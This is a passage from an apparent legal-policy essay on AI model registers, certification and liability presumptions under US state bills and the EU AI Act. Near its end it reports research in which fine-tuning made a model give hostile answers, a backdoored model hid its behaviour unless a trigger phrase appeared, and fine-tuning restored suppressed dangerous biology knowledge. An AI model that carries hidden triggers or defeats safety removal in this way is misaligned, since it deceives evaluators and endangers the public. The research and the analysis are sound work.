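Under the clause, the statement identifies the developer but does not have to identify any of its models. If one company sells a frontier model to another, the sale triggers a renewal, but the renewed statement does not have to name the model or the buyer. Two companies that both claimed to own the same model could each file a correct statement and appear on the list. A court deciding which of them owned it would learn almost nothing from the register.

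The bill's technical threshold also limits what the government would see. The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the register. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 set the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to Quartz (2026).

New York has already enacted a similar duty in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The registration section, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its online portal on 10 November 2026. The table compares the New York duty with section 4(k) and with the registry McKernon and colleagues designed.

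| | Model registry proposed in 2024 | FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | RAISE Act registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the entry | Each model | The developer | The developer |
| What the developer files | Size, training data, security, test results and other technical details | Names, offices, owners and contacts | The same, plus anything else the state office requires |
| Who can read it | Mainly government officials | Anyone can see which developers have filed | Anyone can see which developers have filed |
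| Renewal | Review twice a year | Every year, or on a model's transfer or a material change | Every two years, or on a model's transfer or a material change |
| Penalty for not filing | A percentage of annual turnover | $10,000 a day | $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing |
| Examination of the model before filing | None | None | None |

Press coverage of the New York portal has emphasised fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The registration section sets a separate, much lower penalty for failing to file, but allows the state to impose others as well. The federal fee on developers would pay only for running the register, while New York's charge on them covers administering the whole article of law that includes registration.

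New York's experience also gives a practical reason to begin with a record. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services runs the register, and it got its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An office that small can collect names and owners, but it could not credibly certify the most capable models. The state has assigned independent evaluation to a separate research centre at Binghamton University, which will work with the office.

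The New York register may not last. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act is meant to override closely related state laws on frontier safety, including the RAISE Act.

### False confidence

Supporters of a binding entry want buyers to rely on it instead of repeating one another's tests, but that reliance is also a danger. If three hospitals each examine a model, one may catch a fault that the other two missed, whereas a single mistake in an official finding they all rely on exposes patients at all three. A weak test would do less damage if buyers did not treat its result as final.

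Today's tests are probably weak. Hadfield argues that there is no established science for evaluating the risks of a particular AI system, or for reliably removing them. Drug companies have such a science, so they know which risks to look for and how to run a clinical trial and analyse the results. AI developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The methods are mostly ad hoc and keep changing as models change.

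An outside tester who can only send prompts and read the answers can't tell how much of a model's good behaviour comes from a filter placed around it. The tester also can't easily know whether the developer changed the model after the test, or which of several models answered a given prompt. A seal that said only "certified" would leave out these doubts, and a school or hospital would have no reason to suspect them.

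A bare record can mislead people too. A developer could advertise that it had registered with the Department of Commerce, and some customers would take that for approval. The 2023 proposal encourages this reading to some extent, since Hadfield and colleagues expect registration to help separate "scrupulous actors" from companies with troubling motives. But a careless developer can fill in a form as well as a careful one, and a filing that accurately describes a dangerous model is still valid.

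Confidential filing makes the misunderstanding more likely. Under Hadfield's scheme, a buyer would have to confirm that a model's registration was valid but would have no right to read the test results in the entry. The buyer would see only a yes or a no, which looks much like a certificate. Publishing the results, or at least stating beside each entry that no official had examined the model, would reduce this risk. The FRONTIER Act and the RAISE Act reduce it in another way, by listing companies instead of models.

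The heavier burden of a record-only register falls on deployers. A hospital can't easily test a frontier model, and a list of developers' names and owners would not help it do so. If the law gives the hospital no finding to rely on, the hospital must hire its own experts, trust the developer or do without the model. Supporters of a binding entry are right about this burden. But because the tests are weak, an official finding might still leave the hospital with the risk, even if it saved the hospital the work.

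### Keeping courts and regulators free

A register that only records claims makes no official finding that later evidence would have to overturn. A regulator who learns that a model helps people build biological weapons does not first have to explain why the government called it safe. A person injured by the model can argue that the developer tested it badly, and a court can decide that on the evidence.

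The filing may itself become useful evidence in a negligence case, which can depend heavily on what the developer knew and when. A dated description of a model's known risks would make it hard for the developer to deny later that it knew about them. The registries that Hadfield and McKernon propose would hold such descriptions, which could be used as evidence if a court could obtain confidential filings. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement would help little because it does not cover risk, but the separate report on each model could serve the same purpose.

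However, freedom to act on new evidence is of little use to a regulator that lacks the power to act. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 illustrates the problem. Developers would hire independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

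The report would not stop the model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft under which the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

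Under this draft, then, an evaluator's finding is little more than a record. The draft protects developers against a mistaken evaluator, and against an official who wants to punish a company for other reasons. It also leaves a dangerous model in use during litigation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would not have to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft would probably make a suspension order harder to get than it is under existing law, because it would stop state courts from issuing one on grounds of catastrophic risk.

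The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June proposal to block models that fail their safety tests. Under the draft, such a model could go ahead until the government proved that disaster was close. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that the draft would still serve as a starting point for negotiation.

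These objections concern the burden of proof, and a record-only register doesn't require Anthropic's answer on that point. The FRONTIER Act pairs its register with emergency orders that the secretary of commerce could issue before having to defend them. Legislators who choose a record-only register would need to include a similar power, because otherwise officials could learn of a danger from the register and have no quick way to stop it.

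Hadfield would build the power to suspend a model into the register. Buyers would have to check a model's registration, perhaps every time their software called on the model, so suspending its entry would cut off its use almost at once. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". The entry would have more force than a stored deed, because suspending it would make the model unlawful to use. It would still not certify that the model was safe. But if officials can suspend models for danger, people may reasonably infer that the models still registered are safe. That inference would be sound only if officials had examined those models, and the proposal requires them to receive disclosures, not to test models.

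### When a filing becomes an approval

A procedure can be called registration and still work as a licence, and China is the usual example. Hadfield notes that China has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots, and in the same article describes a 2024 Chinese draft security standard as governing "the licensing of AI models". The draft required a generative model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly".

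If a developer can complete its filing only after the model passes a test, the government is deciding which models may operate, not just recording a claim. That does not mean the Chinese government guarantees the models it admits. Hadfield does not report what the authorities say a completed filing proves, and a pass would show only that the model gave enough of the answers the examiners wanted. A chatbot could pass and still help someone write malicious software.

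The Chinese case is evidence that calling a register a record does not ensure that it stays one. Much depends on whether an official can reject a filing, and on what grounds. Section 4(k) lists what a statement must contain and gives the under secretary no express power to reject a complete one. New York's section is looser, because a statement must contain "all the information required by the office". The office could use those words to ask for test results, then treat a filing with poor results as incomplete. Nothing suggests that it plans to, but a legislature that wanted only a record could prevent this by listing the required contents in full and requiring the registrar to accept any complete statement.

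Some supporters of registration would not object to the change if legislators made it openly. Hadfield and colleagues describe registration as a foundation for licensing in areas that need it, such as models that help to run the power grid. They also contrast their proposal with the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft in 2023. The draft would have required developers of models like those behind ChatGPT to enter details in a public database and meet other duties at the same time.

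The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to meet safety requirements and to register in a database. The database entry does not settle whether a provider has met the requirements. To determine that, the Act relies partly on a separate presumption of conformity for systems that follow recognised standards.

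## The case for a rebuttable or limited legal effect

A rebuttable presumption, such as the EU's presumption of conformity, gives a finding some legal force without making it final. Legislators can also make an entry conclusive on some questions and give it no weight on others.

The case for a rebuttable or limited effect begins with the quality of the tests. A good outside test of an AI system is useful evidence, but a record-only register does not require a court to give it any weight. However, no tester can examine everything. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. If every entry were conclusive, a court might have to accept a finding of safety from a tester who never considered the danger that harmed the plaintiff.

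### Ohio's presumption against liability

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* shows how much detail a rebuttable presumption needs. An organisation that wants to verify AI systems would apply to the state attorney general for a licence as an IVO. Its application would have to include a plan that names the risks it will check, defines an acceptable level for each, and explains how it will measure whether a system stays within that level.

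The attorney general may grant the licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. An advisory council, whose members cannot work for AI companies, may take over this job. If the plan is adequate for only some risks, the licence covers only those risks.

A developer or deployer can then ask the IVO to verify a model or an application built on one, but does not have to. The IVO checks that the system keeps the named risks at an acceptable level. It then continues to monitor the system and can order corrections. The IVO must withdraw the verification if the company stops meeting its requirements, refuses to cooperate with monitoring, breaks its own AI policies or ignores a correction.

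A verification therefore covers only particular risks. An IVO might verify that a hospital's system keeps drug-dose errors below a certain rate. That verification would not cover leaks of patients' records unless the IVO was also licensed for that risk and had checked it.

The legal benefit arises when somebody sues for personal injury or property damage caused by the system. The court must presume that the defendant is not liable if three conditions hold:

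- A licensed IVO had verified the system, and the verification was in force when the injury happened.
- The injury arose from a risk that the IVO had a licence to verify and did verify for this system.
- The system belongs to the right market segment, if the licence is limited to one.

A claim for discrimination or for a purely financial loss would fall outside the presumption.

To rebut it, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, as Maisva (2026) explains in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*. That is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's misconduct was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. The misconduct must also be of a kind on the bill's list. The defendant must have:

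- acted intentionally, wilfully or recklessly;
- obtained the verification through material misstatements or omissions;
- failed to do what it told the IVO it would do;
- failed to meet an express condition of the verification;
- kept from the IVO a newly identified risk or other information the IVO required; or
- failed to carry out a correction the IVO had ordered.

The list does not include ordinary carelessness or a mistake by the IVO. On the natural reading of the bill, the presumption protects a hospital that did nothing on the list, even if a patient proves that the IVO's dosing test was badly designed and that the system should never have passed. HB 628 is therefore much more protective than the phrase "rebuttable presumption" suggests. By contrast, under the version of California's SB 813 that presumed due care, a plaintiff could have challenged the presumption with evidence that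 the developer had been careless.

Ohio's exceptions concern the defendant's own conduct, like the fraud exception in a Torrens statute. If a developer deceives the IVO, the patient can rebut the presumption against the developer but not against a hospital that knew nothing about the deception. Similarly, the honest lenders in *Frazer v Walker* kept their mortgage because someone else had committed the forgery.

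The bill is stricter with IVOs. The attorney general must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan is misleading, if the IVO seriously departs from the plan or loses its independence, or if new technology has made its methods obsolete. The attorney general must also revoke the licence if a verified system causes a material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent. If the public interest requires it, the attorney general can first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem.

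The rule on material harm gives IVOs a strong reason to avoid lenient standards, but it fits badly with the rest of the bill because an acceptable level of risk is rarely zero. A system can perform exactly as verified and still hurt someone. The bill does not say what happens to an IVO's other clients when the IVO loses its licence. One accident might leave all of them without the presumption, or courts might hold that the earlier verifications survive.

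Changes to an IVO's plan raise a similar problem. They can take effect as soon as the IVO notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to reject them. In the meantime, the IVO could verify systems under requirements that the attorney general later finds inadequate.

Representative Ty Mathews introduced HB 628 in December 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three committee hearings in March 2026. Fathom and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce testified in favour, as did Gillian Hadfield, who had helped to propose the national registry of models. (The two ideas are compatible, since a government can require every developer to register and let some of them seek verification too.)

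FastDemocracy's bill tracker showed no vote on Ohio's HB 628 by late July (*License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*). On 9 November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the legislature was unlikely to pass AI rules by its December deadline. If the bill fails by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next General Assembly.

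### Minnesota's missing rebuttal clause

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) follows the same plan, but the commissioner of commerce, not the attorney general, would license IVOs and would have to delegate powers to an advisory council. Its presumption against liability covers the same kinds of lawsuit and depends on the same three conditions.

The two bills differ in legal effect because only Ohio's has a clause on rebuttal. Minnesota's SF 4636 does not require clear and convincing evidence, limit the plaintiff to listed kinds of misconduct, or require that the misconduct caused the injury.

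Minnesota's general rule on presumptions, Rule 301 of its Rules of Evidence, would probably govern how the presumption could be rebutted. Under that rule, a party who faces a presumption has to produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuading the court stays where it was. In a negligence case the plaintiff already has both burdens, so the presumption would add little to what the plaintiff has to supply. A judge might give it more effect, reasoning that legislators must have meant it to achieve something, but the text contains no higher standard to apply.

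A plaintiff may be able to show that a hospital was careless but not reckless, and that the carelessness caused the injury, even though the hospital kept all its promises to the IVO. In Ohio the presumption would defeat the claim, but in Minnesota the claim could go to a jury.

Minnesota's bill would also make evidence easier to find, because an IVO would have to keep for ten years all its records of assessing and monitoring a system. Ohio's bill requires an IVO to keep only the documents it used to prepare its annual report. Plaintiffs in Ohio would need the other records more, because several of the grounds for rebuttal there depend on what a company told its IVO.

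SF 4636 has not become law either. track.mn's *SF4636* shows that the bill went to the Senate commerce committee on 23 March 2026 and was still there in June, after the regular session had ended. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Commerce Finance and Policy Committee Minutes* (2026) record that a House committee heard an amended companion bill, HF 4544, on 7 April and laid it over, setting it aside without a vote on passage. Fathom's head of state policy was the only outside witness. Supporters would have to start again when a new legislature meets in January 2027.

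### Presumed to comply, but still open to challenge

A presumption is more useful to a company that would otherwise have to prove something. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to show regulators that the system meets requirements including risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 40 of the EU AI Act makes that easier. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators presume that a system that follows a cited standard meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* repeats that the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

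EN 18286, the first standard for the Act, shows why that limit matters. It covers a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which the provider controls its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited the standard in October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A provider could follow every procedure and still build an inaccurate system, so following EN 18286 cannot support a presumption that the system is accurate.

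Because the presumption gives standards legal force, it also matters who writes them and how. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make their development more transparent.

Nobody has yet tested the arrangement on high-risk systems in full operation. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers.

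Frontier models mostly come under separate rules for general-purpose models. Their developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance, but under the amending law these codes do not create a presumption of conformity.

A system that follows a standard can still face regulatory action if it turns out to be dangerous. Article 82 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority that finds such a risk must require the company responsible to eliminate the risk, and may set a deadline. The Commission then reviews whether the authority's measure was justified.

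The authority can accept that the system complies and still act, so it does not have to rebut the presumption of compliance first. This weakens one argument for a record-only register, because an official finding need not prevent a regulator from acting if the law provides from the start that a compliant system may be unsafe.

### Aircraft and the divided entry

Under American law, the effect of an aircraft's registration depends on the question being decided. The Federal Aviation Administration registers an aircraft to the person who appears to own it. Under section 44103(c) of title 49 of the United States Code, the registration certificate is conclusive evidence of the aircraft's nationality for international purposes, but not in a case under American law. The certificate is not evidence of ownership in a case where ownership is or may be in dispute.

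It makes practical sense for registration to settle an aircraft's nationality but not its ownership. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, an aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it. Foreign officials need to know which country is responsible for an aircraft, and they cannot hold a hearing each time one lands. A mistake about ownership could deprive someone of the aircraft, so courts decide that question.

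Rival buyers of an aircraft rely on a separate federal record of sales and mortgages, which has its own priority rule. In *Philko Aviation v. Shacket* (1983), a seller sold a new aeroplane to the Shackets, who paid and took delivery but recorded nothing. The seller then sold it again, to Philko. The US Supreme Court held that an unrecorded sale could not defeat the rights of an innocent later buyer, but left open whether Philko had known about the Shackets. The aeroplane's nationality was irrelevant to the dispute.

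An AI register could divide the legal effect of each entry in a similar way. An entry could be conclusive on which company must answer to the regulator and on whether a deployer had permission to use a system on a given day. Deployers need those answers immediately and should be able to rely on them even if the registrar later finds a mistake. The same entry could carry no weight as evidence that the system was safe or that the registered developer owned the model.

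This design protects a deployer from a charge that it used an unlawful system, but it does not relieve the deployer of testing the system. That relief was the main attraction of a binding entry, and to provide it, the entry must also carry some weight on safety.

### One overdose under each design

Suppose a hospital uses a certified AI system to recommend drug doses. The system recommends ten times the correct dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient suffers kidney damage. The certificate was in force at the time and covered dosing errors. The patient sues the hospital for negligence.

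Under a bare record, the patient has to prove, on the usual civil standard, that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The table shows how other kinds of entry would change the case. The presumption in its second row puts the burden of disproving it on the patient, which Minnesota's general rule would not do.

| Legal effect of the entry | What the hospital must show | What the patient must prove |
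|---|---|---|
| Bare record | Nothing at the outset | Carelessness that caused the injury |
| Rebuttable presumption that the system met its dosing standard | That the certificate was in force | Carelessness that caused the injury and, if the claim depends on the system falling short of the standard, that it did |
| HB 628's presumption against liability | That the bill's three conditions hold | Listed misconduct that caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence, as well as the ordinary claim |
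| Conclusive entry that the system met its dosing standard | That the certificate was in force | Carelessness that caused the injury, without disputing that the system met the standard |

Suppose the certifier's test was faulty. Under a bare record, the patient can argue that the system was inaccurate and that a careful hospital would have noticed. The rebuttable presumption that the system met its standard leaves that argument open, but the patient needs evidence, probably from an expert, that the system fell short. A conclusive entry rules out any argument that the system missed its standard. Under HB 628, the faulty test makes no difference unless the hospital also did something on the list.

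The results change if the test was sound but the hospital ignored a warning. Suppose a pharmacist reported two wrong doses a month earlier, and the managers told neither the nurses nor the IVO. The patient now has a good case under a bare record, and almost as good a case under either kind of entry about the dosing standard, even the conclusive one, because the complaint is about what the hospital did with the warning.

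HB 628 makes this case harder for the patient. Failing to warn the nurses might be ordinary carelessness, which is not on the list, unless the patient can show it was reckless. Failing to tell the IVO is on the list if the IVO's rules required a report, but the patient would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the missing report caused the overdose. The hospital could reply that the IVO would not have acted within a month.

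A rebuttable entry can protect a defendant more than a conclusive one, because HB 628's presumption covers the defendant's whole liability and the conclusive entry in the table covers only one fact about the system. Legislators who want courts to keep control need to limit what an entry establishes, as well as allow people to challenge it.

### Does a presumption only move the lawsuit?

Critics can object that a lawsuit would continue despite a presumption, with the parties arguing over whether the plaintiff has rebutted it. The California fiscal notes that predicted more complex trials under SB 813 support this objection. HB 628 would certainly create new disputes, which could include whether an overdose arose from the verified risk or from a nurse's typing error, whether an omission was material, and whether an earlier report would have changed anything.

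Some of those questions are easier to answer than the open-ended one they replace, which is whether a hospital took reasonable care with a new kind of AI system. For example, a court can decide mostly from documents whether the hospital sent the IVO a required report. If the patient has no evidence of listed misconduct, a judge can dismiss the claim before trial. This saves the hospital and the court a good deal of work, but mainly by defeating claims that might have succeeded under the ordinary standard.

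The patient would also need to see the documents, which the hospital and the IVO hold. A court can order them to hand over only what they have kept, so a short retention rule would undermine the right to rebut the presumption. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the presumption to affect very few civil cases in the near term because the technology is new. Judges might therefore take years to work out what the bill's terms mean, and early defendants would get less certainty than the bill seems to offer.

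The objection is stronger against Minnesota's version. If the plaintiff can rebut the presumption with the evidence that any negligence claim already needs, the trial goes on much as before, with an extra argument about whether the three conditions hold.

A presumption limited to one fact about the system is easier to defend. Federal pesticide law similarly treats registration as initial evidence that a product complies with the registration rules. Under such a presumption, the hospital would not have to call the certifier's engineers in every case to explain how they tested the system. A patient with no reason to doubt the test could concentrate on what the hospital did. If a patient had evidence that the test was flawed, the court should be free to examine that question.

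## Can an entry settle that a changing AI system is safe?

A legislature can order courts to accept a certifier's finding that a model is safe, but if the model is dangerous, the order does not change that, and the register entry remains wrong. Land registers mostly avoid this problem because the law itself creates ownership. If a Torrens registrar enters Ben as owner on the strength of a forged transfer, indefeasibility can make Ben the owner and so make the entry accurate.

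### Facts that the law can create

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle distinguishes brute facts from institutional facts. Brute facts, such as the presence of snow on Mount Everest, exist without any human institution, while institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being a five-dollar bill, exist because people collectively accept them. Searle's formula for institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". A document that the registrar has entered (X) counts as a transfer of ownership (Y) under a Torrens statute (C).

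Searle imagines a tribe that surrounds its territory with a wall strangers cannot climb. Over the years the wall crumbles to a line of stones. The stones still keep people from crossing, but only because people accept them as a boundary.

Permission to deploy a model works like the line of stones. It matters because companies, regulators and courts recognise it. Safety is more like the original wall. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so even if everyone agrees to call it safe.

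Another philosopher, Barry Smith, extended this kind of analysis to paperwork in *How to Do Things with Documents* (2012). Unlike a spoken promise, a document lasts, and people can sign it, stamp it, amend it, register it or pass it on. Smith uses "document acts" to mean the things people do with documents to create or change rights and obligations. Registering a Torrens transfer is an example. The entry's durability is an advantage there because a lender can rely on it twenty years later. A recorded safety finding lasts just as long, but the system it describes may change within weeks.

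The best reply is that "certified" and "permitted" are legal facts too. If a statute provides that a model is certified once an approved body enters it on the register, then the entry makes it certified as surely as a Torrens entry makes Ben an owner. A bank that only wants to know whether it may lawfully use the model doesn't need to look beyond the register.

As the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance missing from the list counts as "new", even if chemists have known about it for a century, and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. The list settles whether a chemical is legally new, but not whether it is poisonous.

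So the reply succeeds for permission, and for certification if that is only a status. It does not show that registration can settle whether a model is unlikely to hurt anyone, which is what most buyers hope a certificate means.

A statute can blur the difference by giving a technical-sounding judgement a legal definition. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with the disclosure register, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Part of that is a value judgement about how much danger a given benefit justifies, and a legislature can decide who makes it. But registering an assessment does not correct a mistaken estimate of the probability of a disaster, such as putting the chance of a mass poisoning at one in a million a year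 when it is closer to one in a thousand.

### A sample entry

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larch, registers a model called Larch 4. The entry makes seven statements, and registration affects each of them differently.

| Statement in the entry | What registration could make true | What it could only report | What later evidence could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: Larch | Larch answers to the regulator for this model | Larch trained the model | Somebody else trained it |
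| Model: Larch 4, with a code identifying its file | The permission covers this file | Larch is running this file | Larch is running another file |
| Filed: 3 March 2028 | This is the official filing date | The papers arrived that day | A clerk entered the wrong date |
| Test: 1,000 four-choice questions on dangerous biology, without tools | Nothing | The tester ran this test | The tester skipped some questions |
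| Result: 27% correct | Nothing | The model got this score | The tester scored the answers wrongly |
| Permission: deployment allowed from 1 April 2028 | Larch may deploy the model | Nothing | The regulator should withdraw permission |
| Finding: catastrophic risk is acceptable | The certifier has officially made this finding | The risk is acceptable | The risk is too high |

Larch 4's March score of 27% suggests that it has little knowledge of dangerous biology, since guessing would get about 25% of four-choice questions right. Suppose that in June a second tester lets the model search the web, and it scores 70%. The March score is still an accurate record of the March test, but it no longer supports the finding of acceptable risk. The registrar should withdraw the finding and keep the March score on the register, because a court may later need to know what the certifier relied on.

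A hospital that used Larch 4 in May acted lawfully because the permission was in force, and the June result need not change that. If Larch obtained the permission by lying, legislators could treat it as void from the beginning, but the hospital would then have broken the law without knowing it. They could avoid this by withdrawing permission only for the future and penalising Larch separately for the lie.

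Making the finding conclusive would bar anyone from disputing it in court, but it would not change what Larch 4 can do.

### Which model the entry describes

A plot of land stays where it is. Its owner may build on it or divide it, but the registrar learns of any division because each new plot needs its own folio. Larch, however, can change Larch 4 overnight without telling anyone.

Larch may change the system by training the model further or by connecting it to a web browser or a payment system. A customer may fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on a smaller set of examples. If Larch publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, compress them or merge them with another model's.

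Larch's entry identifies the model by a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same code. With the widely used SHA-256 function, which produces a 256-bit code, changing one number in the file changes about half the bits, and a different file would match by chance only about once in 2^256 attempts. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. An inspector with access to Larch's servers could therefore recalculate the hash and confirm that the company is running the file that the certifier tested.

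A hash is often too strict a test of identity. Larch might store each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper chips, a technique called quantisation. The compressed model might behave almost exactly like the original, but its hash would be completely different. An inspector could not tell from the two hashes that one model came from the other.

It can also be too loose, because a system can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Larch could give the model new tools, remove a filter that blocks harmful answers, rewrite its standing instructions or let it spend longer on each problem. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file and leave the original weights untouched. The certifier could also hash the instructions, filters and tool settings, but then the entry would go out of date whenever Larch corrected a spelling mistake in the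 instructions.

A hospital that uses Larch 4 over the internet never receives the file, so it cannot calculate the hash. It has to rely on Larch or on an auditor who can inspect Larch's servers.

### Small changes and different test results

Experiments on fine-tuning suggest that a register can't ignore small changes to a system, because even these can change its behaviour. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

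The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, repeated each question many times, and had another model grade the answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning the model expressed hostile aims or gave harmful advice. In some, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

Two comparison models did not show the effect. One was fine-tuned on secure code. The other was fine-tuned on the same flawed code, but the users in its examples explained that they wanted it for a computer security class. The harmful and harmless training sets contained much the same code, so a registrar given only a description of the change ("6,000 programming examples") could not have identified the hostile model without new tests.

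A new test might not have been enough either. The researchers trained another version to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain phrase. It answered the unrelated questions normally unless the phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected, and is not a general rate. A broader set drew fewer misaligned answers. A hostile answer in a chat is also very different from a hostile act. Even so, the original model's clean record on these questions was accurate but very weak evidence about the fine-tuned model.

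Fine-tuning can also restore abilities a developer has tried to remove. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues examined eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge from a small open model, Llama 3 8B. They tried to recover the knowledge with eleven kinds of attack, five that altered only the input and six that altered the model's internal activity or weights. Even the best removal methods failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

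Larch 4's score of 27% could have the same weakness. The model might lack the knowledge, or Larch might have suppressed it so that ordinary questions don't bring it out. Suppression may be good enough if Larch keeps the weights private and controls all fine-tuning, but if Larch publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill and equipment could reverse the suppression. A certifier who wants the finding to cover published weights would have to fine-tune the model as part of the test and report how much effort it took to recover the knowledge.

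### When a modified model counts as new

Under European Union guidelines, whether a changed model counts as the same model depends partly on who changed it. For general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats everything from the start of the main training run onwards as one model, as long as the original provider does the work or has it done. Larch could therefore retrain Larch 4 for years without creating a new model, but it would have to keep its technical documentation up to date. If Larch 4 were classed as posing systemic risk, a class that broadly covers the most capable models, Larch would also have to assess that risk continuously. One entry could then cover the model's whole life, but it would need more than a single dated finding.

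Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training Larch took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company would become a provider under this test if its modification took more than 2 × 10^25.

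The Commission chose a fraction because training takes more computing as either the model or the amount of data grows. Training on the same thousand documents takes more operations with a large model than with a small one, so a fixed number would apply unequally to the two.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of a standard figure, which is 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for others. In Larch's case the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of what it would be if Larch disclosed the true number. Customers who modify Larch's model would therefore become providers, with all the duties that follow, after using less computing than if Larch had disclosed it.

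Those duties are lighter than the original provider's in some respects, because the modifier has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently pass the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider. It also says that the guidelines do not bind courts, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

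Fine-tuning on the 6,000 examples that changed GPT-4o would fall far below the limit. A low limit would impose a model developer's paperwork on every shop that fine-tunes a chatbot on its catalogue, so the limit is a sensible way to decide whose name belongs on an entry. But it is a poor guide to whether the old test result still applies because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

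SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold instead. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It would not have covered the GPT-4o experiment either.

A rule triggered by modification can also discourage useful changes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says that under the EU's July 2026 amendments, systems already in service when the high-risk rules begin to apply will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. An operator could avoid the rules by leaving an old system unchanged, even if an update would make it safer.

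The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding a feature. A model modified in this way needs the same public report as a new one.

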